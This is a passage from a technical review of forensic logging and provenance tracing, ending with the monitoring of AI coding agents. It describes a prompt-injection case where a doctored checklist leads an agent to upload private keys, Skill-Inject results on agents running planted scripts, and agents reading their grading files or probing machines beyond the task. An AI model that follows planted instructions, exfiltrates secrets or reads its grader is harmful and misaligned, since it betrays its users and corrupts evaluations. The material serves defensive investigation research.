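Investigators often turn a system-call log into a provenance graph. *ProGQL* (2025), which describes a query system for these graphs, defines the nodes as processes, files and network connections. The edges are system calls and point in the direction the data moved. In the stolen-key run, edges lead from sync_cache.sh to the shell that executes it, from the shell to curl, from id_rsa to curl, and from curl to drop.example.net.

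The method goes back to *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, first published in 2003). Their software started from a single detection point, such as a suspicious file, and found the files and processes that could have affected it. They tried it on real attacks against computers set up as bait, and in each case it highlighted the attacker's way in. For the stolen keys, a backward trace from drop.example.net reaches curl, then id_rsa and the shell, then the script and the agent's own process. A forward trace from the script finds anything else the script changed.

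Both kinds of trace depend on time order. *ProGQL* defines two events as a chain only if the first delivers data to the node where the second begins, and the first started before the second ended. A process that writes a report at 10:00 and first opens a contract at 10:05 can't have put the contract into that report. A graph with a single node per process doesn't show this, so some systems use versioned graphs. *vCause* (2026) explains that these graphs add a new copy of a node each time its state changes.

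A trace also needs an unbroken chain, because an investigation stalls when the log is missing a node or link (*SherAgent*, 2026). These gaps can occur when recording starts too late. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested attack detectors on logs from two commercial security services with about 15,000 users in total, and found that attackers may already be inside a system before anyone installs the detector.

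### Dependency explosion

Suppose a long-running process reads 50 files and then writes 20. In a system-call log, each output could contain data from any of the inputs, so there are 50 × 20 = 1,000 possible links. If each output draws on two of the inputs, 40 of those links are real and 960 are false. A backward trace from one output returns 50 files instead of two. If each of those 50 was written by a separate process that also read 50 files, the next step back could return 2,500.

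Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, called this "input-output dependence explosion". It remains a recurring problem, especially with long-running processes, according to *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026). Because of the false links, if one of the 20 outputs is an upload to an attacker, the owner has to treat all 50 files as stolen.

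Treating every possible link as real is at least cautious. As long as the log contains every read and write, the 1,000 possible links include all 40 real ones.

An investigator can find the real links by tracking data inside the process, which is called taint analysis. The tracking software labels each byte with the file it came from. Each value an instruction produces gets the labels of all its inputs, so the sum of a number from file A and a number from file B has both labels. When the process writes a file, the labels on the written bytes identify the sources. In the example, ideal tracking would leave exactly the 40 real links.

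Branches make the rules for spreading labels harder to set. A program might read a secret setting and write "yes" or "no" depending on its value, which reveals information about the setting without copying any of its bytes to the output. Tracing can miss this link unless labels follow branches, but labels that do can spread to unrelated data and create false links.

The main obstacle to instruction-level tracing is its runtime overhead. *Rain* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2017) puts the overhead of always-on instruction-level logging at 4 to 20 times a program's normal running time. It puts the overhead of system-call logging at under 10%, although its comparison includes some system-call recorders with overheads of 20% or up to 30%.

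### Rain: replaying only the suspicious part

Rain, a system by Ji and colleagues, avoids the overhead of recording instructions by recording a program's inputs. A program that receives the same inputs in the same order executes the same instructions, so an investigator can reproduce them later. Rain works in four steps.

1. While the computer is in use, a module in the operating system's kernel logs system calls with their arguments and results. Rain also stores whatever a program couldn't recompute for itself, including the contents of the files and network messages it received, signals from other processes, random numbers, and the order in which its threads ran. All of this goes to a separate analysis machine.
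2. An investigator or a security rule supplies a starting point. It might be a host that a partner has reported as malicious, or a downloaded file whose hash differs from the original.
3. Rain traces backwards or forwards from that point through the system-call graph and discards everything it can't reach. It also skips a process if the read in question came after the write.
4. Rain re-runs the remaining processes from their stored inputs. It tracks labels instruction by instruction, but only between the relevant read and the relevant write.

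Rain has to record every program, because nobody knows in advance which one an investigator will need to replay.

One test is modeled on StrongPity, an attack that infected more than 1,000 systems in 2016 through tampered file-transfer and archiving tools. In the test, a tampered Firefox extension reads a finance manager's documents and sends data to the attacker. The system-call log shows several file reads and a connection to the attacker's site, so any of the files read might have leaked. After the replay, Rain identifies a single leaked file, ctct1.csv.

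The other four tests came from attack exercises run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. Ji and colleagues asked three questions about each of the five attacks, such as where the attack came from or what it affected. They calculated what share of the links allowed by the system-call log were false.

| Attack | False links, system calls only | False links after replay | Process groups replayed in one query |
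|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered browser extension | 55.6–69.1% | 0% | 34 of 720 |
| Scan of the internal network | 66.6–84.7% | 0–23.4% | 13 of 138 |
| Stolen screenshots | 77.4–90.5% | 0% | 5 of 99 |
| Spying through the camera | 29.8–44.2% | 0% | 19 of 141 |
| Spying through the microphone | 29.3–48.2% | 0% | 11 of 310 |

Across the 15 questions, an average of 59% of the links in the coarse graph were false. Replay removed all the false links for 13 questions. For the other two, some remained because labels had spread through branches to unrelated data. The evaluation includes no figure for real links that Rain missed, so it supports conclusions only about false positives.

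The selection in step 3 makes the method practical. Rain replayed 82 of 1,408 process groups (5.8%) in the queries shown in the last column. Each of these queries took 6 to 51 minutes, on recordings that covered half an hour to three hours.

Recording slowed a standard set of processor benchmarks by 3.22% on average, and a set for multi-core machines by 5.35%. These benchmarks mostly compute, so they give a system that mainly records input and output little to record. When Ji and colleagues copied a large archive, downloaded a video, compiled a library and loaded a news site, the overhead reached 50%. A coding agent that installs packages and compiles programs probably resembles those tasks more than the benchmarks.

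The stored data came to 2.5 to 4 gigabytes a day on a desktop computer, or less than 1.5 terabytes a year. Storing that much is cheap, but the data is sensitive because Rain keeps the data that programs read. Its record of the stolen-key run would include a copy of the private key.

Rain also relies on the kernel, so an attacker who takes over the operating system can falsify everything recorded afterwards. It needs a good starting point too, which detectors can supply, but they also raise false alarms. On computers whose normal activity changed often, three of the five detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested had false-positive rates above 23% with no attack under way.

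### PalanTír: data flow from a branch trace

*PalanTír* (Zeng, Zhang and Liang, 2022) argues that record-and-replay systems need modified software and often slow down multi-threaded programs too much. Its system uses Intel Processor Trace, as ARCUS does, to record which branches a program takes.

A branch trace contains no data values, but an investigator who knows which instructions ran can still follow many labels. For example, an instruction that copies register *b* to register *a* moves the label from *b* to *a* whatever the value is. PalanTír follows labels this way in three stages.

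Before any incident, PalanTír examines the program file and picks out the functions that could connect an input, such as reading a file, with an output, such as sending a message. This step reduced the code to examine by 85% on average across 15 common Linux programs. PalanTír then summarizes how labels move through each remaining basic block. For example, if a block copies *b* to *a*, adds *c* to *a*, and copies *a* to *d*, the summary is that *a* and *d* now have the labels of both *b* and *c*. PalanTír can apply this summary every time the block runs.

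While the program runs, the processor records branches and Linux's ordinary audit system records system calls. During an investigation, PalanTír reconstructs the sequence of blocks, finds the instructions that made system calls, and matches them in order to the calls in the audit log. It then applies the block summaries, working from each input to each output, and marks the real links in the provenance graph.

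Memory is harder to follow than registers because the address an instruction uses may depend on unknown data. PalanTír represents such addresses with symbols and follows chains of them only to a set depth. It also limits how deeply it analyzes functions outside the selected code. These limits keep the analysis manageable but can cause it to miss real links. For Sendmail, a mail server, the results were accurate only when both limits were at least two.

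In one test, an administrator downloads a batch of software packages with wget, and one package contains a malicious install script. The script copies a secret file into a web server's public folder, where the attacker collects it. In the system-call graph, 101 network requests could have been the source of the script, and hundreds of local files could have gone to the attacker. PalanTír identified which request delivered the script and which file was stolen.

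Zeng and colleagues tested PalanTír on four simulated attacks involving seven programs, and it produced no false links and missed none. On the same tasks, the tracking engine from RTAG, a later replay system from Ji's group, was equally accurate. PalanTír took 77% to 96% less time, not counting the advance work on each program, which took from seconds to about an hour. Four attacks are a small sample, and the results show only that a branch trace can match the accuracy of replay on tasks of this kind.

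PalanTír slowed the processor benchmarks by 4.5% on average and common Linux programs by 3.7%, though the slowdown for individual programs ranged from 1% to 28%. These figures exclude the audit system's own slowdown, so they aren't directly comparable with Rain's.

The two designs differ most in storage. A server in everyday use by one student produced 98 to 112 gigabytes of branch trace a day, at least 25 times Rain's daily total on a desktop. A month of it would take up about three terabytes. Zeng and colleagues suggest discarding each trace once PalanTír has analysed it, since the links can stay in the graph. At the roughly eight megabytes a second reached in their tests, processing a full day's trace would take three to four hours. That looks feasible for a single server, but only for programs PalanTír supports. Two of its limits apply to web browsers: it can't yet track labels through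 code that a program generates as it runs, and it doesn't handle programs with graphical interfaces.

### ALchemist: dividing a program's work into units

A less resource-intensive approach is to divide a process into units of work, such as one email or one web request, and link inputs to outputs only within each unit. In the example of 50 inputs and 20 outputs, suppose the process handles ten tasks in turn, and each task reads five files and then writes two. The order of events alone leaves 550 possible links, because an output can't depend on a later input. Dividing the process by task leaves 10 × 5 × 2 = 100, and keeps all 40 real links if the tasks are independent.

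Lee and colleagues modified programs so that their logs marked where each unit began and ended. *ALchemist* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) notes that companies often can't do this because software vendors may refuse to support altered programs. It instead uses logs that many programs already write. Firefox can log which tab is active, and the email program Thunderbird logs which message the user opens. The operating system's audit log lacks this information. For example, Thunderbird keeps all messages in one inbox file, so every message looks the same at the system-call level.

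The audit log also records details that the programs' own logs leave out. When Firefox loaded CNN's home page, its own log gained 2,583 entries and the audit log gained 107,140. ALchemist matches entries in the two logs by process, file or network address, and time. It assigns an unmatched system call to the same unit as the matched call before it. Within a unit, it assumes that each output depends on all earlier inputs.

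Yu and colleagues tested ALchemist on eight machines over a week, with 14 staged attacks hidden among normal use. It identified every unit that belonged to an attack. An average of 92.8% of the audit events it included were part of the attack, and it found 99.6% of the events that were. It missed no audit events in 13 of the attacks and 28 of 307 in the other. Compared with ordinary audit logging, it added 1.1% to running time and 6.8% to storage.

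The researchers also rebuilt NoDoze, an earlier system that removes common events on the assumption that attacks look unusual. It found only 90.8% of the attack events. In one attack, the victim downloaded a malicious file from a webmail site, and NoDoze discarded that connection because people visited the site often. Removing common events to reduce false positives can therefore cause false negatives.

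ALchemist loses detail within each unit. In the worked example, 60 of the remaining 100 links are false, and if one task reads five confidential files and uploads one, the investigator can't tell which one was uploaded. ALchemist also needs a parser for each log format, and it relies on logs written by programs that the attacker may control. *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) explains that every method that divides programs into units assumes the program is intact, because an attacker who controls it can manipulate the log. Yagemann, Noureddine and colleagues (2021) examined attacks that exploit this weakness.

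An agent's tool calls aren't independent in the way browser tabs are. In the stolen-key run, the agent read the doctored checklist in one call and ran the script in a later one, so an investigator who treated each call as a separate unit would lose the link between them. Treating the whole session as one unit would keep the link but make everything the model had read a possible cause. Instruction-level tracking wouldn't solve this either. A language model typically computes each word of its reply from all the text it has been given, so labels from every document would spread to every reply. This argument rests on how models work rather than on experimental results, but it suggests that the methods in these studies suit the programs an agent starts much better than the model itself.

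### Commercial logs on Windows

Most of this research used complete system-call logs from Linux. According to Liu and colleagues, companies in practice keep the output of endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record a condensed selection of events. Carbon Black, the product they studied, records that a process opened a file or a network connection, but not the individual reads and writes or when the access ended.

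False links are more common with EDR logs than with system-call logs. Suppose process 1 writes to file A and then reads file B, and process 2 later reads file A. With a system-call log, an investigator can rule out a link from B to process 2, because process 1 wrote to A only before reading B. The EDR log records only that process 1 accessed both files. The investigator therefore has to treat the link as possible, because process 1 might have written to A again at any time before it ended.

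Windows adds another problem because many of its operating system services run as ordinary programs. Requests that stay inside the kernel on Linux therefore appear on Windows as communication between processes. In the researchers' data, one Windows service process was linked to more than 1,900 other processes.

Liu and colleagues recorded six machines in normal use for three weeks and staged an attack on them over roughly the last ten days. The attack graph for the Linux file server had 33 nodes and 53 edges, while the graph for a Windows server with a roughly similar workload had 3,173 nodes and 6,360 edges. The largest graph, for a workstation, had 24,124 nodes. Every machine's graph still connected the origin of the attack to its effects, but a person could hardly have picked out that connection.

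They reduced the graphs with four rules of thumb:

- Ignore 80 Windows services that, according to a manual review, don't pass data between programs.
- For services that do pass data on, follow only links that occur within two seconds of each other.
- Merge files and settings with similar names and locations.
- Remove files and settings that only one process in the graph used.

Together, the rules made the graphs 91% to 98% smaller. The Windows server's graph shrank to 248 vertices and 478 edges, with all the attack steps still present and connected. But the researchers chose the two-second limit because it worked on their own data, and an attack with a longer delay could fall outside it. The largest graph still had 527 vertices, too many to read easily.

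The last rule would also be risky in a theft investigation. If curl was the only process in the graph that opened id_rsa, the rule would remove id_rsa. The graph would still show the path from the script to the attacker's server, but no longer what the attacker took.

### Detail that investigators can still recover later

In these experiments, the coarse logs usually recorded the attack, and their main fault was that they allowed too many other explanations. How much this matters depends on what someone needs to learn from the log. An owner who doesn't know which of 50 keys leaked can replace all 50, at some expense, but an investigator with 101 possible sources for a malicious script may not be able to say where the attack came from. Treating every key that might have leaked as leaked also works only if the log includes every relevant type of event. CrowdStrike's EDR product, for example,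 appears to have no event for reading a file, so the theft of a key could be missing from its log.

A stored system-call log can't be converted into an instruction-level one, because many different computations produce the same system calls. Rain can recover instruction-level detail because it records the program's inputs, and PalanTír can because it records the branches the program took. Both require the operator to start recording before the attack.

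A recorder like Rain on an agent user's computer would store the model's replies along with other network data. An investigator could then re-run the agent's software with the same replies, without contacting the model, and see which one led it to start sync_cache.sh. Rain treats remote machines as black boxes, though, so the replay couldn't show how the model produced that reply. Asking the model again might not reproduce the reply, since the same prompt can lead to a different answer.

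## Attack steps that leave no record

Replay and data tracking can narrow down the explanations for events in a log, but they can't recover an event missing from the log, so the resulting false negative is permanent. An event may be missing because it was unobservable, meaning that none of the sensors could register it. It may also be missing because it was unrecorded, meaning that a sensor could have registered it but the operator hadn't switched that sensor on, hadn't paid for its output, or had already deleted the record. Both cases leave the same gap in the log, so the operator needs to tell them apart earlier, when deciding what to record.

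### Counting the missing steps

Investigators normally can't count the events missing from a log because they don't have a full account of what the attacker did. Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, solved this by staging seven software supply-chain attacks based on real incidents. In this kind of attack, the attacker tampers with something that victims install willingly, such as a package from a public code library. The researchers ran the attacks on machines that also did ordinary work, such as web browsing and software updates.

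| Scenario | How the attacker got in | System | Records collected | Records with an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stegano | Python package with a misleading name, which fetches code hidden in an image | Windows | 23,534 | 656 |
| Starter | Similar package, which adds itself to the startup folder | Windows | 53,978 | 78 |
| Parallel | JavaScript package that runs several scripts at once during installation | Linux | 88,674 | 289 |
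| NPMEX | Two JavaScript packages that do harm only in sequence | Linux | 188,270 | 51 |
| 3CX | Tampered installer | Windows | 7,453 | 833 |
| CloudEX | Leaked credentials for a software build system | Windows | 9,774 | 377 |
| LayerInj | Machine-learning model with a hidden trigger | Linux container | 222,046 | 635 |

On Windows, the researchers used Microsoft monitoring tools, mainly Sysmon, which records events such as process starts, file changes and network connections. On Linux, they collected system and audit logs and the output of Zeek and Suricata, two programs that monitor network traffic. In the container scenario, they added Tracee, which observes programs through the operating system's kernel. They used the attacker's own logs only to establish what had happened.

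Tan and colleagues divided the attacks into 47 steps and checked the victims' logs for indicators of each. They found at least one indicator for 37 steps (78.7%).

| Phase of the attack | Steps with an indicator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Execution of the attacker's code | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Connection to the attacker's server | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Persistence (surviving a restart) | 2 of 2 | 100% |
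| Evasion of defences | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Discovery (exploring the machine) | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Collection (gathering data to steal) | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Credential access | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Nine of the ten missing steps ran entirely in memory. By that stage the attacker had a control program running inside an ordinary process, such as the Python interpreter. The attacker sent it commands or whole scripts over the network, and it executed them without starting a new process or writing a file. The host sensors monitored new processes and file changes, so they had nothing to record. The network sensors recorded the time and size of the traffic but not what the commands did. In the tenth step, encryption hid the content of the payload.

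The missing steps are all in the middle of the attacks. An attacker has to install something to get in and send data somewhere to steal it, and both involve events that common sensors record. But exploring a machine and choosing what to steal can happen inside a program that is already running.

The 78.7% is probably higher than a real investigator would achieve, because the researchers knew the attacker's addresses, package names and timetable and could recognise records that would have meant little to anyone else. The percentages for individual phases are also based on very few steps, and dividing the attacks differently would change them.

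The sensors in the study could not observe these steps, but finer recording could expose some of them. A script that exists only in memory still has to make system calls to list a folder or open a file, so a recorder that kept all such calls and their arguments should catch much of the discovery and collection. It would still miss the script reading a secret that is already in the program's memory. If the private key in the stolen-key example had been in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts, the script could have read it without a system call. The system-level trace would then have shown only the connection to the attacker's host. A replay system like Rain could in principle recover the reading of the key as well.

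### A theft with known limits but unknown contents

In the Stegano scenario, the victim installs colorsapi, a package whose name is one letter different from the genuine colorapi. Its installation script downloads an 8.6-megabyte image and extracts Python code from the lowest-order bits of the pixel values, where changes are invisible to the eye. The code runs inside the Python interpreter and opens an encrypted SSH connection to the attacker's server. The attacker then loads about 265 megabytes of tools into memory, runs a script that searches the machine, packs the results into an archive called info.zip and sends it out over the same connection. The whole attack takes 116 minutes.

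An investigator can use the logs to answer two of three questions well, namely whether a compromise occurred and what caused it. Python had opened SSH connections, which a dedicated SSH program normally does, and this is a strong sign of a compromise. All 73 recorded Python processes had the package's folder as their working directory, which identifies the package as the cause.

The third question, what the compromise affected, is much harder to answer. The search ran in memory and its results left through an encrypted channel, so the connection records can't identify the stolen data. They do show that the Python processes sent about 2.3 megabytes in total, so the archive can't have been larger than that.

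This limit depends on one field in the connection records, the number of bytes sent. In the 3CX scenario, Sysmon recorded outside connections without byte counts, so Tan and colleagues couldn't tell from those records whether any data had left. A coarse record with the right field can be more useful than more records without it.

### Indicators without a causal chain

Even with an indicator for every phase, an investigator reconstructing the attack would still have to show that the installed package led to the later connection, and that this connection carried the stolen data. Provenance graphs represent such links, but here the evidence came from separate sensors that often recorded the same event under different identifiers.

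Tan and colleagues tested how well software could link the steps of an attack. Their program first searched for the main steps expected in each scenario, such as an installation, a download, an outbound connection and a data transfer. It then tried to join neighbouring steps through records that shared a process, user, network session or pair of addresses, or that occurred close together on the same machine. It labelled two steps connected if it found a path of at most eight such joins, and weakly linked if it found no path but the second step came within an hour of the first. It labelled anything else a gap.

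With all sensors available, the program found 13 of the 27 expected steps. It then tried to make eight links, but none was connected. Four were weak, with delays of 2 to 40 minutes, and four were gaps, with delays of 1.8 to 144.8 hours.

The Stegano logs had 656 records with an indicator, yet the program found only the installation, one of the four main steps. The connection records contained Python's traffic to the attacker's servers, but the program's rules didn't classify it as a download or an outbound connection.

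When the researchers checked the 14 missing steps by hand, they found that the rules had overlooked usable evidence in ten cases. In the other four, the evidence was too ambiguous to settle what had happened. The program's poor results are therefore mostly a failure of analysis. Better software could improve on them using the same logs, but it could not recover the nine steps that ran in memory.

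Adding sensors helped only up to a point. Tan and colleagues report that two well-chosen sources improved reconstruction about 1.6 times over the best single source, but that figure compares results from three scenarios with results from six. In the three scenarios with both results, the best single source revealed 5 of 11 main steps, while the best pair and the full set of sensors each revealed 7. They therefore advise operators to choose sources that expose a missing phase or share identifiers with existing sources, rather than simply collect more logs.

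### Storm-0558 and the mailbox log

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and that investigators link to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The main public account is a US government inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

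Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. With it, the group could forge tokens, which services accept as proof that a user has signed in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group use it to open business and government mailboxes too. The group didn't need the victims' passwords or malware on their computers.

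Even an instruction-level trace of a victim's laptop would therefore have contained no sign of the forged tokens. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wasted two days collecting as many phones and other devices as it could because, following Microsoft's initial advice, it suspected that the attacker was stealing tokens from them.

The useful evidence was on Microsoft's servers, in an audit event called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens or downloads items in a mailbox and which application they used. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, explains that the first victim to notice the attack saw these events with an unfamiliar application identifier. The agencies knew of no other audit log that would have revealed the attack.

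That victim was the State Department, whose security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared mailbox access with each application's normal behaviour. The rule raised several alerts on 16 June 2023. It had produced false positives before, and this activity could also have been mistaken for normal use, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Storm-0558 took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

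CISA imitated the attack using tokens it had generated itself and concluded that the attacker couldn't have read the mail without triggering the MailItemsAccessed event. This made the event a robust indicator as well as a revealing one. In Pyramid of Pain terms, it exposed the attacker's method.

### Victims without the log

The State Department had these records because it paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, which included a premium audit service. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few if any of the other victims had bought an equivalent licence.

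On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was a victim and switched on premium logging, which recorded only events from then on. Microsoft couldn't supply the earlier mailbox events because it hadn't collected them for customers without the licence. It had first reported that the attacker accessed Commerce data on 21 June, but the parts of other logs that it shared dated the first access to 6 June. Commerce could not make a complete assessment of its own. The British victims also lacked the detailed logs, so the National Cyber Security Centre had difficulty checking what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

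The price of the log clearly contributed to these victims' failure to identify the attack. If they had had the earlier events, they could have searched them for the unfamiliar application once the State Department had found it. The case that price also delayed detection is weaker. The State Department had three years' experience writing rules for unusual mailbox access, while the Board heard that few organizations examined this very large log in detail, so another victim could have paid for the log and still missed the attack while it was happening.

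Paying customers couldn't always look back far enough either. Microsoft later said that Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's account in 2021, and it advised customers to check their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. An analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023) pointed out that customers with the cheaper E3 licence no longer had logs from before June 2023. Those with the premium E5 licence had logs back to September 2022, about ten of the 27 months. Only customers who had arranged longer storage in advance could check the whole period.

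### What Microsoft changed

In July 2023, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that standard customers would get detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It also raised the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. The changes began to reach customers that September. After a six-month pilot, CISA announced that the expanded logs would be enabled by Microsoft for all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service, whatever their licence. According to a later Microsoft update, premium customers' logs are still kept longer, for one year by default and optionally for up to ten.

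Although access is now free, the log still has gaps. Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* explains that the service stops recording MailItemsAccessed events for 24 hours if a mailbox generates more than 1,000 of them in less than 24 hours. NVISO's *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025) advises investigators to look for such pauses first and, if they find one, to assume that the whole mailbox may have been exposed. According to Petri's *Interpreting the Office 365 MailItemsAccessed Audit Event*, Microsoft says that fewer than 1% of mailboxes reach the limit, but the share could be higher among those that an attacker is reading heavily.

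Log entries can also be too coarse to show which messages an attacker copied. When a desktop email program synchronises a folder, the log records one operation for the whole folder rather than one for each message. The security company LevelBlue says that investigators should then assume the attacker copied everything in the folder. As with the 50 possible keys, this caution works only because the log shows which folder was synchronised.

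### The theft of the signing key

Microsoft never established how Storm-0558 got the key. It considered 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it published what it called the most probable explanation, that the attacker had used the engineer's account to find the key in a crash dump, a file of memory contents saved when a system fails. Microsoft had no log of the theft, and it soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It corrected the published explanation in March 2024.

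Without this evidence, nobody could confirm that Microsoft had closed the route the attacker used, or rule out the theft of other keys. It is also unclear whether this theft was impossible to observe or just not recorded, because that depends on how it happened.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log every access to such keys and keep the records for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. For a key created in 2016 and still working in 2023, a company would have to keep the oldest records for about nine years. This is feasible because a signing system handles a narrow set of events. Branch traces like PalanTír's would come to more than 300 terabytes for one server over the same period.

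### Choosing a level of detail before an incident

The chance that an investigator will find a given attack step can be written as a product:

*P(found) = P(visible) · P(recorded | visible) · P(kept | recorded) · P(recognised | kept)*

Each factor applies only if the previous condition holds, and better analysis after an incident can raise only the last one. For the nine in-memory steps, the first factor was zero with the sensors in use. For the Commerce Department's earlier mailbox events, the second factor was zero, although the State Department's experience shows that the first was above zero.

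If the existing sensor can't observe a step, the operator needs a different one, because keeping more of the same output won't help. The operator can find these steps by staging a harmless version of an attack, as Tan and colleagues did, and checking which steps appear in the logs. Where a better sensor would be too slow or expensive, the operator can at least record the points where data leaves, including the process responsible, the destination and the number of bytes.

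If a step is visible but unrecorded, the remedy is usually to change a setting, buy a licence or add storage. The strongest candidates for logging are events that an attacker can't avoid causing, as CISA found for MailItemsAccessed. Such a log is worth keeping for later searches even if nobody has time to read it every day, but it has to be running before the attack.

The log needed to investigate an AI agent's actions may belong to another company. If an agent reads a mailbox through a cloud service, a system-level trace on the user's machine may show little more than an encrypted connection to the provider. The provider's log can show which messages or folders the agent opened, but the operator has to check in advance whether the subscription includes that log and how long the provider keeps it.

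## What an agent's own log leaves out

Agent software usually logs its own work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves each run as a series of steps, each with the model's stated reasoning, the action it chose and the result. Such a log is the obvious place to start an investigation because nobody has to install a recorder beforehand. Bühler and colleagues see two weaknesses in it as evidence. Its smallest unit is one action, so it omits whatever the action set off. It also contains only what the agent reports, so its reliability depends on the agent's cooperation. Their system, AgentSpy, records the same runs through the operating system.

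### Inside a single action

In the stolen-key example, the action log has one entry, for a script that finished without error. The script uploads every private key in the user's folder, one at a time. The entry would look the same whether the user had one key or ten, but the system calls would include a separate file opening for each key.

The action log also leaves out details of harmless actions. In the bibliography run, an investigator reading it would have expected seven connections, one per title, but there were 35. Later in that run, the agent tried a Google Scholar search script that came with the skill. The action log contains the command and an error message about a missing library, while the system calls show that the script read its own file, contacted no host and opened none of the task's files. Such evidence that an action was harmless can save an investigator as much time as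 an alarm.

An action log describes an attack better when the agent types the harmful command itself than when it runs a script, because the typed command's arguments include the file name and the address. Attackers have good reason to use scripts, though, because scripts are also more likely to work. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) tested agents on 202 combinations of an ordinary task and a skill containing a planted instruction. Some instructions spelled out the harmful action, and others told the agent to run a script. As Bühler and colleagues point out, the scripts succeeded more often, because agents tend to trust executable code without checking it.

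### How AgentSpy records a run

AgentSpy starts each task in a fresh virtual machine, so an attack can run to completion without harming the host. It installs what the task needs, starts the recorder, runs the agent, stops the recorder and copies the results out. The recorder covers every process the agent starts, as well as the agent itself.

AgentSpy uses Linux's audit system and a network monitor to study agents' general behaviour. It leaves out frequent system calls that don't name a file, program or host, such as each read from a file that is already open. This keeps the log manageable, but the logged system calls alone can't show how much of an opened file a program read.

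For security, AgentSpy uses Falco, an open-source program that checks system calls against rules. Bühler and colleagues replaced Falco's default rules with four groups of their own:

- reading passwords, private keys and other secrets;
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace;
- running programs from untrusted locations or gaining extra privileges;
- contacting hosts that are not on the task's list of permitted hosts.

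Each rule tests a single system call. One rule raises an alert when a process opens any file except a public key in an SSH key folder. The alert includes the process's name, command line and working directory for a reviewer to check. In the stolen-key run, curl triggers one alert by opening the key and another by connecting to drop.example.net.

Rules of this kind take little compute and always produce the same result for the same calls. But they can't express a sequence, such as a program reading a key and then contacting an unfamiliar host. A legitimate deployment script would trigger the first alert just by reading a key, unless someone had added an exception for that task.

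### The security test

Bühler and colleagues took one script attack from each of five categories in Skill-Inject: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. They ran each task five times with the instruction to start the malicious script and five times without it, 50 runs in total. In the runs without the instruction, any malicious script stayed in the skill folder. The agent was Codex with the model gpt-5.1-codex-max, which had followed many such instructions in the original benchmark. Each attack left a marker file, so the researchers knew whether it had taken place.

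| Runs | Number | Runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious instruction | 25 | 0 |
| Malicious instruction present, but the agent didn't carry out the attack | 7 | 0 |
| Agent carried out data theft, destruction, denial of service or malware | 14 | 14 |
| Agent carried out the backdoor attack | 4 | 0 |

AgentSpy detected 14 of the 18 attacks that took place (78%), with no false positives in the 50 runs. The four attacks it missed all used the same backdoor. Its script changed the local settings of Git, the version-control program, so that the agent could later send code to an attacker's server. No rule matched, because the settings file was inside the workspace, where the rules permit changes, and the agent never sent anything to the server during the run. The attack would have become detectable only when someone used the new setting.

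The backdoor went undetected more because of the rules than because of the level of recording. Changing a settings file requires a system call to open it for writing, so a stored trace should contain the event. If the script used Git's own command to add the server, the trace would also contain the server's address as a command argument. Bühler and colleagues suggest a custom rule that flags any new server in tasks that have no reason to add one. An investigator who already knew about the attack could run that rule on old traces.

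The sample is too small to say much about error rates in practice. The 18 attacks were repetitions of five scripts, so the 78% depends heavily on how often the agent happened to carry out each one. The 32 runs without an attack raised no alerts, but even if they had been independent, the true false-positive rate could be up to about 9%. That would mean almost 900 false alarms in the earlier example of 10,000 runs. The test also used only one agent and one model. Most importantly for the choice of granularity, Bühler and colleagues didn't test a detector on the action logs from the same runs, so the test can't show how many of the 14 attacks a coarse log would have revealed.

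### Overhead

To measure how much recording slows an agent, Bühler and colleagues timed 12 tasks, running each ten times with the monitoring tools and ten times without. They found no statistically significant difference for any task. The monitored runs had the lower median time in eight of the 12 tasks, which can't be an effect of the tools, because monitoring uses extra processor time and disk space. The agent's own running time varied too much to reveal the tools' effect, with a standard deviation between 7% and 85% of the median.

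With ten runs per condition, the test could detect only large effects. In the data-theft task, the median time was 141 seconds with monitoring and 107 seconds without, but even this 32% difference was not significant. Detecting the differences observed across the 12 tasks would have taken between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. The results suggest only that monitoring makes little difference compared with the agent's normal variation.

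### Misbehaviour behind a correct result

AgentSpy's summaries also revealed unexpected behaviour in runs that nobody had attacked. Bühler and colleagues ran three models three times on each of 77 tasks from another benchmark, and selected the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers then read AgentSpy's summaries of commands, files and hosts. In 16 of the 88 (18%), they found activity unrelated to the task, such as exploring the machine or contacting a web service. In six (7%), all with the same model, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

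An investigator who looked only at the results would have missed all of this. The action log might have shown some of it, since a command that opens a test file would normally appear there. Bühler and colleagues didn't count how many of their findings the log would have shown, but they consulted it whenever the agent's intent was unclear from the system-level summary.

### The agent's report and the log of its actions

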